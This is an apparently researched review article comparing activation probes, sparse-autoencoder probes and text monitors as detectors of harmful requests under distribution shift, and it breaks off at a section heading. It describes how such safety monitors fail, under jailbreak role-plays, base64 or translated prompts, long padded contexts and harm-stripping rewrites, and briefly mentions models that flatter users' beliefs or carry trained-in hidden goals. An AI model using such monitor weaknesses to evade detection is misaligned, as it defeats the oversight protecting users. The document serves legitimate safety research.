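# Interpretability-based and black-box predictors of AI behavior under distribution shift: what the head-to-head tests show

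## What is being compared, and why might looking inside help?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People who run one often want to predict, before any harm occurs, whether a user's request is dangerous, whether the answer the model is about to give is wrong, or whether the model is misleading the user. A black-box predictor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, meaning its text, the probabilities it assigns to its words, or another model's reading of them. Other predictors use activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and part of the field's appeal is the hope that predictors built on them will lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data.

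Tests on in-distribution data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data, seldom separate good predictors from mediocre ones, because almost all of them do well. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared detectors of harmful requests and found that all of them were nearly perfect in distribution, including one that did little more than count words. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data, and this difference is called a distribution shift. Deployed systems encounter distribution shift all the time, because nobody can collect future requests in advance.

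### Four ways to flag a harmful request

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants an alarm when a user asks for help hurting someone. "How can I kill a person?" should set it off, but "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program, should not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on this task. They labeled requests by what the user wants, so a harmful request still counts as harmful when a disguise gets the chatbot to comply.

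A text monitor is a language model or text classifier that judges the request from its words, with no access to activations. The quickest way to make one is to prompt a capable model for a verdict. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), who studied the broader class of high-stakes conversations in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that the judging model often refused to engage, so they compared the probabilities it assigned to two ready-made verdicts. A prompted monitor needs no labeled examples, except perhaps a few for choosing the alarm level. Developers can instead fine-tune a monitor by replacing the model's last layer with a classifier and retraining the whole network on labeled requests. Either way, a second model has to process every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this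 could double the running cost if the monitor is about as capable as the chatbot. However, a text monitor works on any transcript, including one from a model whose internals only its developer can see.

A linear probe takes as input a chatbot's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged one layer's activations over the last eight tokens of each request to get a single vector x of between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. The probe's score is w · x + b, where w holds a weight for each number and b is an offset. Training chooses w and b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low, which Tsatsos did with 450 labeled prompts. Since the chatbot computes its activations anyway, the probe adds only one weighted sum. Kramár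 and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model monitor, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate about one millionth for theirs. The probes and monitors differed, so only the rough scale of these figures is meaningful. Probes can also score the chatbot's replies with little extra compute. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) score an answer while the model is still writing it, and average over consecutive tokens so that one odd token does not raise an alarm.

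Nobody can tell what a linear probe responds to by reading its four thousand weights. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are an attempt to fix that. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is called a latent, and a language model can often write a short description of it, such as "mentions of living rooms", after looking at the texts on which it is active. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of roughly 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. To build a probe, the researchers passed labeled examples through the SAE, computed how much each latent's average value differed between positive and negative examples, and fit a small classifier to the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences. A reader can then look up what those latents stand for.

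A probe on autoencoder latents needs the same labeled data as a linear probe, but it also needs a dictionary trained on a large quantity of unlabeled text for the particular model and layer. Training the dictionary takes considerable compute. Running the finished probe takes little, because each latent has its own activation threshold in the type of autoencoder that Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used, so an operator need only compute the latents the probe uses.

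A mechanism-informed predictor starts from a causal account of how the model does the task, one that researchers have tested by interfering with the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed such an account for harmful requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A chat model wraps the user's words in fixed template tokens that mark where the user stops and the model begins. Zhao and colleagues argued that activations on the last token of the request mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those on the last template token mostly reflect whether the model is going to refuse. To test this, they appended a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers "No". Then they steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it ran. A vector pointing from the average harmless request to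 the average harmful one pushed the answer toward yes, while a vector pointing toward refusal tended to leave it at "No".

Their detector, Latent Guard, is based on this account. At every layer, it checks whether the activations on the request's last token are closer in direction to the average for harmful requests the model refused or the average for harmless requests it answered. If they are closer to the harmful average overall, it flags the request. Latent Guard needs about 100 labeled examples of each kind, plus a record of how the model responded to them, and takes little more computation than a probe.

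The arithmetic is nearly the same as a probe's. Mishra and colleagues found that a linear probe fitted to so few examples at that token arrived at practically the same direction as the line between the two averages. The method uses knowledge of the mechanism to choose where to read the activations. Other mechanism-informed predictors use more of that knowledge. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict whether a model's answer will be correct. They start with an account of the intermediate results the model must compute and locate those results in its activations. For a new input, they transplant the intermediate result into runs on other inputs and check whether the answer changes accordingly. This requires a verified account of the task and familiar inputs on which somebody has already checked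 the model's answers. It also requires several extra runs of the model for each prediction, so not every internal method needs as little compute as a probe.

### Why activations might help, and why they might not

Looking inside a model might help because behavioral tests cannot cover every possible input. Huang and colleagues point out that the space of inputs to a language task is combinatorially large. Suppose a chatbot refuses all of a thousand harmful test requests. It might be recognizing harm, or it might be reacting to words such as "bomb" and "poison". Both explanations fit every test result, but they predict different responses to a request that describes a bomb without naming it. They also correspond to different computations inside the network, so a predictor that tracks the computation responsible for the refusals might reveal which explanation is right before such a request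 arrives. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a model that is consistently right must be using some systematic solution, so a run in which that solution is missing is suspect.

For harm detection, Mishra and colleagues split the case for looking inside a model into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a language model, because of its size and training, forms a richer representation of a request than an ordinary text classifier could extract. The second is that this representation contains more information about harm than the model's refusals show, so a probe could catch harmful requests that the model wrongly agrees to.

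A probe is itself fitted to examples, so it can learn patterns that don't generalize. Smith and colleagues distinguish three things a predictor can pick up from its training data. Noise is specific to the particular examples, and more data averages it out. True signal predicts the label everywhere. A spurious correlation predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and more data from the same source doesn't remove it. In their own dataset, the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so the absence of a question mark was evidence of harm. A probe fitted to such data can score perfectly on held-out examples even if it detects punctuation rather than harm.

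*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something like this happens in practice. A language model rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the rewritten prompts, so a probe can evidently rely on phrasing even though it reads activations.

Part of the hope for SAE probes was that they would rely less on incidental cues. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the dictionary has latents for those concepts, then a probe restricted to a handful of latents should have less room to use incidental cues than one with thousands of free weights. Smith and colleagues started from this hypothesis and later listed ways it could fail. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts,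 the dictionary may lack the right latents, or it may also contain a good latent for an incidental cue such as question marks, in which case sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true signal.

For a fixed model, the activations on a request are a function of the request's text, so they hold no information about the request that the text lacks. At best they hold it in a form that a simple classifier can use. But whether the model will refuse or is about to make a mistake depends on the model as well as the text, so a predictor that sees only the text may be unable to tell. Mishra and colleagues warn that a harm detector may instead be detecting the model's plan to refuse, which usually correlates well with harm. Such a detector can still catch near-refusals, but it cannot catch a harmful request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

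### Three steps, three separate tests

Moving from a text monitor to a mechanism-informed predictor takes three steps: from text to activations, from activations to interpretable features, and from features to mechanism. Each step requires extra resources, and the final predictor's success does not show which step was responsible. For example, if a predictor built on a causal account beats the model's stated confidence, a plain linear probe might have done so too.

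A study testing the effect of using activations instead of text should keep everything else the same. A probe trained on thousands of labeled prompts and a language model given a one-paragraph instruction differ in far more than access to activations. Mishra and colleagues use a cleaner design that varies only the representation. They fit the same simple classifier to the same labeled prompts twice, once on activations and once on sentence embeddings, which are summary vectors that a small separate model computes from the text.

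Testing whether interpretable features add anything means comparing an SAE probe with a linear probe on the same layer and labels. Smith and colleagues also fit a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which measures how much relevant information the reconstruction loses. The natural way to test whether mechanism adds anything beyond features is to compare a probe placed by rule of thumb (at the last token or last layer, say) with a predictor that reads the variable identified by causal experiments. Huang and colleagues call features chosen by rule of thumb "causal-agnostic".

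### What kinds of shift there are

Some shifts change the surface of a prompt but not the task or the right answer. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the prompts in three of their datasets, and Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about whether an item's price lies between two bounds.

A change in prompt length is a harder case. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A probe that averages over all tokens can miss a harmful sentence because the harmless text dilutes its score. A probe that uses the highest-scoring token has hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm.

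The source of the data can change while the task and format look much the same. Kramár and colleagues took harmless training traffic from one Google product and test traffic from another. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations written by a language model and tested partly on real ones, such as medical dialogues. They also measured how much it helped to add as few as 32 examples from the new setting. A stricter practice is to leave an entire dataset out of training and test on it, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does for malicious prompts.

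Unlike these shifts, disguise is deliberate. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by putting the request in a role-play or adding a persuasive justification. Smith and colleagues trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also put harmful text inside harmless requests, such as counting its words. Without these prompts, a detector could do well by reacting to anything alarming.

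Finally, the task or the model can change. A predictor of cheating on one kind of test may have to work on another kind. Tsatsos kept the task the same and changed the model, applying probes from a base model unchanged to models that developers had later trained from it. Real deployments tend to combine several of these shifts, and a method that works under one may fail under another. Kramár and colleagues found that no detector was best on all the shifts they tested.

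### What AUC measures and what it hides

Most of the comparisons report AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

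An alarm needs more than a ranking. It needs a threshold, and AUC takes no account of one. Suppose the alarm sounds above 0.5, and suppose a shift in the data then adds 0.4 to every score, or subtracts 0.5. (Raw probe scores are not probabilities, so they can go above 1 or below 0.)

| | Harmful | Harmless | AUC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
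| All scores +0.4 | 1.3, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All scores −0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too, but the once useful alarm now goes off constantly in one case and never in the other. The scores of real probes shift in this way. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public collection, and the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. The AUC also fell, so the ranking had worsened too, but an operator could not have learned from the AUC alone that the probe was missing most of the toxic prompts.

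AUC understates the importance of false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they choose a threshold, and McKenzie and colleagues report, alongside AUC, the share of cases caught when only 1% of harmless ones are flagged. Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the chatbot refused, then count the harmful prompts it catches. This compares the detectors' rankings fairly at a realistic false-alarm rate, but setting the threshold requires labels for the unfamiliar test prompts, and an operator facing a new shift in live traffic has no such labels.

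## Do sparse features help detect dangerous requests in unfamiliar forms?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested whether probes on SAE latents recognize dangerous requests in unfamiliar forms better than probes on raw activations. Anthropic published a mildly encouraging result in October 2024, but Google DeepMind published a discouraging one in March 2025 and scaled back its SAE research partly because of it.

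### Anthropic's test on bioweapons-related prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts related to bioweapons from harmless ones. (SAEs are a form of dictionary learning.) They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They were interested in classifiers partly because a classifier might miss different requests from the ones that get past a chatbot's own training, in which case a company could use both.

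The researchers used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had a dictionary of about a million latents. They took activations from the middle layer of each model. The training prompts and most of the test sets were synthetic, but people wrote the prompts in one test set. The researchers fitted one classifier to the raw activations and another to the latents, with a penalty on the second that pushes most of its weights to zero.

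The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined activations across the tokens of a prompt. The simplest method uses only the activations on the last token. Max-pooling instead records the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt, so it can pick up a latent for dangerous pathogens that is active on a single word in the middle of a long message, which a last-token classifier may miss. Max-pooling gave the classifier roughly 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and the latents beat raw activations on every synthetic test set only when max-pooling was used.

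Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on far more biology text than a general-purpose SAE would get, so that it would learn more precise biology latents. The extra text improved the classifier on every test set except the human-written one.

The best evidence for latents came from a test set of synthetic prompts that the researchers translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or re-encoded, for example in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. With a dictionary trained on text that was 90% biology, the classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the classifier on raw activations had 0.90. This means the latent classifier ranked about 4 in every 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt in the wrong order, and the raw-activation classifier about 10. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before translation. In one example, the researchers rewrote a harmless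 medical question about recovering from pneumonia in text-message spelling. The raw-activation classifier's label changed, but the latent classifier still labeled the question harmless.

On the human-written prompts, however, raw activations did slightly better. The researchers were unsure why, but suggested that max-pooling may give the classifier so many latents that it overfits the synthetic training data, which contained spurious correlations. For example, requests for academic formatting usually came with harmless prompts. When the researchers added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, the latent and raw-activation classifiers both rated almost all of them harmless.

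I would give the small loss on human-written prompts about as much weight as the larger gain on translated ones. Operators have to deal with both, but every real user is a new author, and a new author changes the topics, phrasing and length all at once, while translation keeps the content the same. The gain on translated prompts also comes from only one test set.

Two details make it harder to credit the gain to interpretable features. First, the biology-heavy dictionary was trained on a lot of unlabeled biology text, and the raw-activation classifier had no equivalent training. Second, the researchers trained a classifier on the SAE's residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations, so the information about harm is not confined to the features. They guess, but did not test, that the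 SAE's training penalty makes the latents' values too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the residual. Kantamneni and colleagues later re-tested the pooling advantage and did not find it consistently when they compared against probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

Bricken and colleagues described raw activations as a strong baseline and a possible first choice when accuracy matters more than being able to interpret the classifier.

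### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and wanted to know whether they could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. Smith and colleagues explain that nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare an SAE's features against. The team therefore compared SAEs with good baselines on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. It chose detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar disguises, partly because it expected SAEs to do better there.

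The training set combined harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The shifted test set contained a different collection of harmful requests, toxic-looking prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data.

They then made both classes harder. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, four of which appeared in training and two only in the shifted test. Most were role-play scenarios, and one was a string of text produced by an automated attack. The researchers preferred weaker jailbreaks for training, which made the shifted test harder. The harmless look-alikes contain harmful text. In training, the model had to count the words of that text or ignore it as one item in a list. In the shifted test, it had to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words.

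This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same source, and 3,850 shifted examples. The team trained all its probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with nine billion parameters. Max-pooling worked only slightly better than reading the marker that ends the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model collects information about harm at that marker, which would leave little for pooling to add. Pooling mattered more for Anthropic's biology prompts, possibly because the evidence in them was more spread out.

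The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The SAE probes did worse. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training set, although the best one came close to the linear probe in some configurations. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and a probe with about 20 fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same source. On the shifted data, however, it still did worse than the linear probe, contrary to the team's prediction.

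The linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than the probe on the original activations. The table shows by how much.

| Probe on the reconstruction from | Shortfall, training data | Shortfall, new data from the same source | Shortfall, shifted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

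For the original SAE, the shortfall was about 27 times larger on shifted data than on new data from the same source. An in-distribution test would have suggested that the reconstruction lost almost nothing relevant. If the shortfalls are in AUC, like the other results, this probe scored about 0.95 on shifted data. It would then put about 49 of every thousand pairs in the wrong order, compared with one at an AUC of 0.999.

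The team first suspected that its SAEs were badly suited to the task. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Those for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's replies, so they might have lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in chat. The team tried training SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones. Both helped to a similar extent, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

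The researchers also tried starting the fine-tuning from different SAEs, resetting some of the latents at random to make room for chat concepts, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these changes made a clear difference, though the researchers acknowledge that their setup may be too noisy to detect small ones. Because the gap remained after several of the obvious fixes, it is less likely that one poor choice in training the SAEs caused it.

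### What a near-perfect baseline can and cannot show

DeepMind's test could show that SAE probes were worse than linear probes or about as good, but not that they were meaningfully better, because the linear probe's AUC of 0.999 left at most 0.001 to gain. Anthropic's test left more room for improvement. Its raw-activation classifier scored 0.90 on translated prompts, and the latents scored 0.96.

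The linear probe's score shows that the activations contained the information needed to classify the shifted prompts, in a form that a weighted sum can use, so the SAE probes failed at an achievable task. The score also shows that a probe with thousands of free weights does not always overfit badly to its training data. The risk of such overfitting was the main reason to expect a sparse probe to do better.

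DeepMind's test does not show what happens when linear probes break down, as they do under some shifts. Wang and colleagues found that probes kept flagging prompts after rewriting had removed the harm, and Kramár and colleagues had to deal with harmful requests buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens. DeepMind's shifted prompts were shorter because the team avoided long jailbreaks to save computing time, and many of its jailbreaks were variations on role-play. Smith and colleagues say they cannot confidently extrapolate to every kind of shift.

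The researchers also used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which they removed before training. They assume the linear probe would otherwise have learned these differences and done worse on the shifted data, though they think they could have found them without SAEs.

The reported comparison also did not include a text monitor. The probe's near-perfect performance shows that activations are enough to classify this test set, but a classifier that reads only the text might have done just as well. The harmless look-alikes make that harder for a simple word counter, though perhaps not for a capable language model.

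### Marks and Nanda on what the test measured

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the experiment was worth doing but disagreed about what it showed. In a public exchange with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split a model's activations into human-understandable concepts with nothing missing, might not have helped. A probe restricted to a few of those concepts might still generalize no better than a linear probe, because the concepts that best separate the training examples may not be the right ones for unfamiliar data.

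Marks thought the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. That hypothesis is about classifiers, and someone could test it without an SAE, or even a neural network, by having people label each request for a handful of concepts and fitting a simple rule to the labels. Marks thought it could have been true, but that the arguments for it were fairly weak to begin with. He thought a fairer test of interpretability would be to have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use.

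Marks also objected to counting the linear probe as an interpretability method. Someone who trains a probe and uses only its output never looks at what the probe's direction means, so he thinks such a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline, like any other classifier. On this view, DeepMind's result is evidence that interpretability as a whole is less needed for this kind of task, and provides little evidence about SAEs in particular. Under either reading, the result supports using activations but counts against the further step of breaking them into readable features.

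Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason he had changed his mind. Several other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed, the SAEs had known defects such as missing features, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He said his own team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. But he argued that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful on tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with SAE probes that were slightly worse than linear probes. He thought a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

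I think Marks is right that the probes on a few latents may have done worse because they were restricted to a few concepts. His argument does not cover the reconstruction probe, which was not sparse and had the same freedom as the ordinary linear probe but still lost about 0.04 to 0.05 on shifted data. That loss comes from the SAE, so it partly supports Nanda's side.

One commenter objected to the task itself. Smith and colleagues labeled requests according to a human idea of harm, but an SAE is supposed to find the concepts that the model uses. If the model's concept differed slightly from the human one, an SAE that found it would be working as intended but would still perform worse than a probe trained directly on the human labels. The commenter suggested that failing to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it, would be stronger evidence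 against SAEs. DeepMind's study did not test this, because it labeled harmful requests as harmful even when the model complied.

Marks and his critics also disagree about when to expect interpretability to outperform other methods. Marks thinks it is most valuable when developers cannot collect data that isolates the problem. For example, a model might tell users what it believes is true, or what it expects them to believe. When the user is right, both behaviors produce the same answer, so labeled examples of correct answers cannot tell them apart. One participant in the discussion doubted that this would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into their data as into interpretability. Harmful intent is a poor test of this disagreement, since examples are plentiful and people can label them.

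Marks later argued in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* that researchers can show an insight is real by using it to solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, he argued that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behavior. By that standard, an ordinary classifier should have been the favorite in DeepMind's test.

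### How DeepMind changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Studies from other groups also influenced them, including the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and negative results on using SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge and to steer their behavior. The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for a while, and that it thought the field had over-invested in SAEs. It still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained model behavior. It also concluded that linear probes work well and need little compute, and that developers could already use them to monitor models for unsafe behavior.

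By the end of 2025 the team had given up its ambition of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now starts with a concrete task that tracks progress toward a safety goal, and tries complicated methods only when the simplest ones fail. It reports that the prediction behind the March study, that a sparse SAE probe would generalize better out of distribution, "by and large seems to have been false". The team also criticizes its own earlier work for measuring progress by how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, since nobody knew how much accuracy was enough for any practical purpose.

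The team still describes SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Once researchers know what they want to detect, the team recommends building a labeled dataset instead.

The same post mentions a counterexample. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese technology company Rakuten describe SAE probes that detect personal information, such as names and addresses, for Rakuten's AI agents. The companies report that these probes generalized from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has an interest in the result. The DeepMind team also points out that the SAE loses on the English-only data.

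This resembles Anthropic's result, where the latents had their clearest advantage on translated and re-encoded prompts. The reason may be that latents represent meanings shared across languages, while a probe on raw activations picks up more from the language of its training examples. Two cases are not much evidence for this explanation, and other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

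DeepMind also kept releasing SAEs for others to use. *Gemma Scope 2*, released on December 19, 2025, covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. The release includes tools made for the chat versions of the models, which DeepMind recommends for studying jailbreaks and refusals. DeepMind presents them as tools for understanding and debugging models, which fits the team's view of what SAEs are good for.

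The team has preferred probes for detection. Nanda told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Kramár, who had also worked on the March study, later developed the activation probes for Gemini that he and his colleagues described in 2026.

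## Does the result hold across many datasets?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested SAE probes on one kind of harmful request, so a quirk of the task could explain either result. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the comparison on 113 datasets in a paper at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. They looked for conditions in which an ordinary linear probe should struggle: very few training examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. They hoped that the benefit of using only a few meaningful latents would outweigh the information an SAE loses there.

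### The datasets and the probes

Each dataset pairs texts with a yes-or-no question. In 21 of them, the question is only whether a particular phrase, such as "credit card", occurs in the text. Other questions are much harder, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

The researchers ran every text through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and saved the activations on the last token at layer 20. They trained five kinds of baseline on those activations. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, was most often the best. The others were logistic regression on a few principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), a nearest-neighbor method that copies the labels of the most similar training texts, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), and a small neural network.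 They tried ten settings for each method.

The SAE probes used the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. If z_i is the value of latent i, its score is

d_i = | average of z_i over the "yes" examples − average of z_i over the "no" examples |

A latent that averages 4.0 on spam and 0.2 on ordinary messages scores 3.8, the difference between the two averages. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the k highest-scoring latents, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Because the ranking treats each latent separately, it can miss one that helps only in combination with others.

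In a preliminary run, dictionary size hardly mattered. Probes did better with a larger k, and with SAEs that allow more latents to be active on each token. The researchers therefore used six SAE probes per dataset, pairing the least sparse SAE at each of three dictionary sizes with k = 16, which is easier to interpret, and k = 128, which is more accurate.

### The "quiver of arrows" test

With six SAE probes and 113 datasets, anyone who looks at the test scores will find some cases in which an SAE probe wins. But an engineer who has to choose a probe can't see test scores in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated the engineer's choice with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow:

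1. Train all the baselines and measure their AUC on validation data, a portion of the training examples set aside for this purpose (about 205 of 1,024).
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the one in step 3. The difference is what the engineer gains by having SAE probes available.

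The difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The engineer chooses the SAE probe for its higher validation score and loses 0.02 in test AUC. Each additional candidate is another chance for a lucky validation score, and the researchers acknowledge that this works somewhat against the SAE probes. They also compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline without the quiver, and the SAE probes still did worse.

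With plenty of balanced training data, an engineer choosing by validation score would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than when choosing only among baselines. On the other 99 tasks the engineer picks the same baseline either way, so the difference is exactly zero. The average over all 113 tasks therefore understates the effect on the 14 where the choice changed, but it does show that switching to SAE probes based on validation scores did not help overall.

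The researchers had expected this result under good conditions, so they also tested training sets as small as two examples and shares of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes were then selected on up to 40 datasets, partly because several methods get a perfect validation score on a handful of examples and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE probe. The average test AUC still didn't improve. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation labels wrong too, so they stopped choosing methods by validation score and compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

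They repeated all of these tests except the one on distribution shift, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a different collection of SAEs. SAE probes had a clearer advantage on a few datasets than they had on any dataset with Gemma, but on average they again showed no gain.

The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which probably helped the baselines. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team's post about the paper, pointed out that a model may represent a concept with a few clean features at some other layer. At the wrong layer, a linear probe can still combine many weakly related features, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot. The commenter wanted the quiver to include every method at several layers. Someone replied that the choice of layer somewhat favors linear probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The team also gave the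 SAE probes a slight advantage by choosing k and the SAEs based on test AUC across the same datasets, which an engineer wouldn't have.

### Eight shifted datasets

The quiver method does not work under distribution shift because it chooses a probe using validation data from the original source, which are a poor guide to which probe will do well on the shifted data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, training both on unshifted data and testing them on 300 shifted examples for each of eight datasets.

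| Question about the text | Datasets | How the test data differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this historical figure male, American, or a politician? | 3 | Altered spelling or form of names, or cartoon characters instead |
| Does the text contain "living room", "social security" or "control group"? | 3 | Text translated from English into another language |
| Is the sentence grammatical? Does one text entail another? | 2 | Deliberately harder versions from an existing benchmark |

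Logistic regression generalized better overall than the SAE probes. The researchers picked out three datasets on which the SAE probes did badly, and these include one from each row of the table, so translation was not the only problem. Removing misleading latents recovered only a small part of the lost performance. One latent that picked out "living room" almost perfectly in English did not activate on the French phrase.

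Eight datasets are enough to cast doubt on the idea that SAE probes are reliably more robust, but not to establish much more. If each dataset were a fair coin toss between the two kinds of probe, logistic regression would still win at least six of the eight about one time in seven. The datasets are also not independent, since three use the same collection of historical figures and three search for a phrase in translated text. Small test sets add noise. With 300 examples, half of them positive, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026, although some of that error cancels when both probes are tested on the same examples.

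The SAE probe may also have been weaker than necessary. The researchers chose an SAE with 131,000 latents because published descriptions of those latents already existed. It averages 114 active latents per token. The same collection includes an SAE of the same size that averages 193, and the team's preliminary run had favored less sparse SAEs. A less sparse SAE might have narrowed the gap. The shift test also covered only one model and one layer.

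The results on the translated datasets are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, where latents had their clearest advantage on translated and re-encoded prompts. The dictionaries might explain the difference, since Anthropic had trained its own on a large amount of biology text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used a general-purpose one. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's classifier could draw on many latents from anywhere in a prompt, whereas finding a phrase may depend on one or two latents that happen to be specific to English. Neither group tested these explanations against each other, but it now looks doubtful that latents generally carry meaning across languages.

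DeepMind's test is better evidence on some of these points, because it used many more shifted examples and several versions of the SAE. But it covers only one task, so the evidence against SAE probes under shift consists of one careful test on harmful intent and a much noisier test on a wider range of tasks.

### A favorable result that did not last

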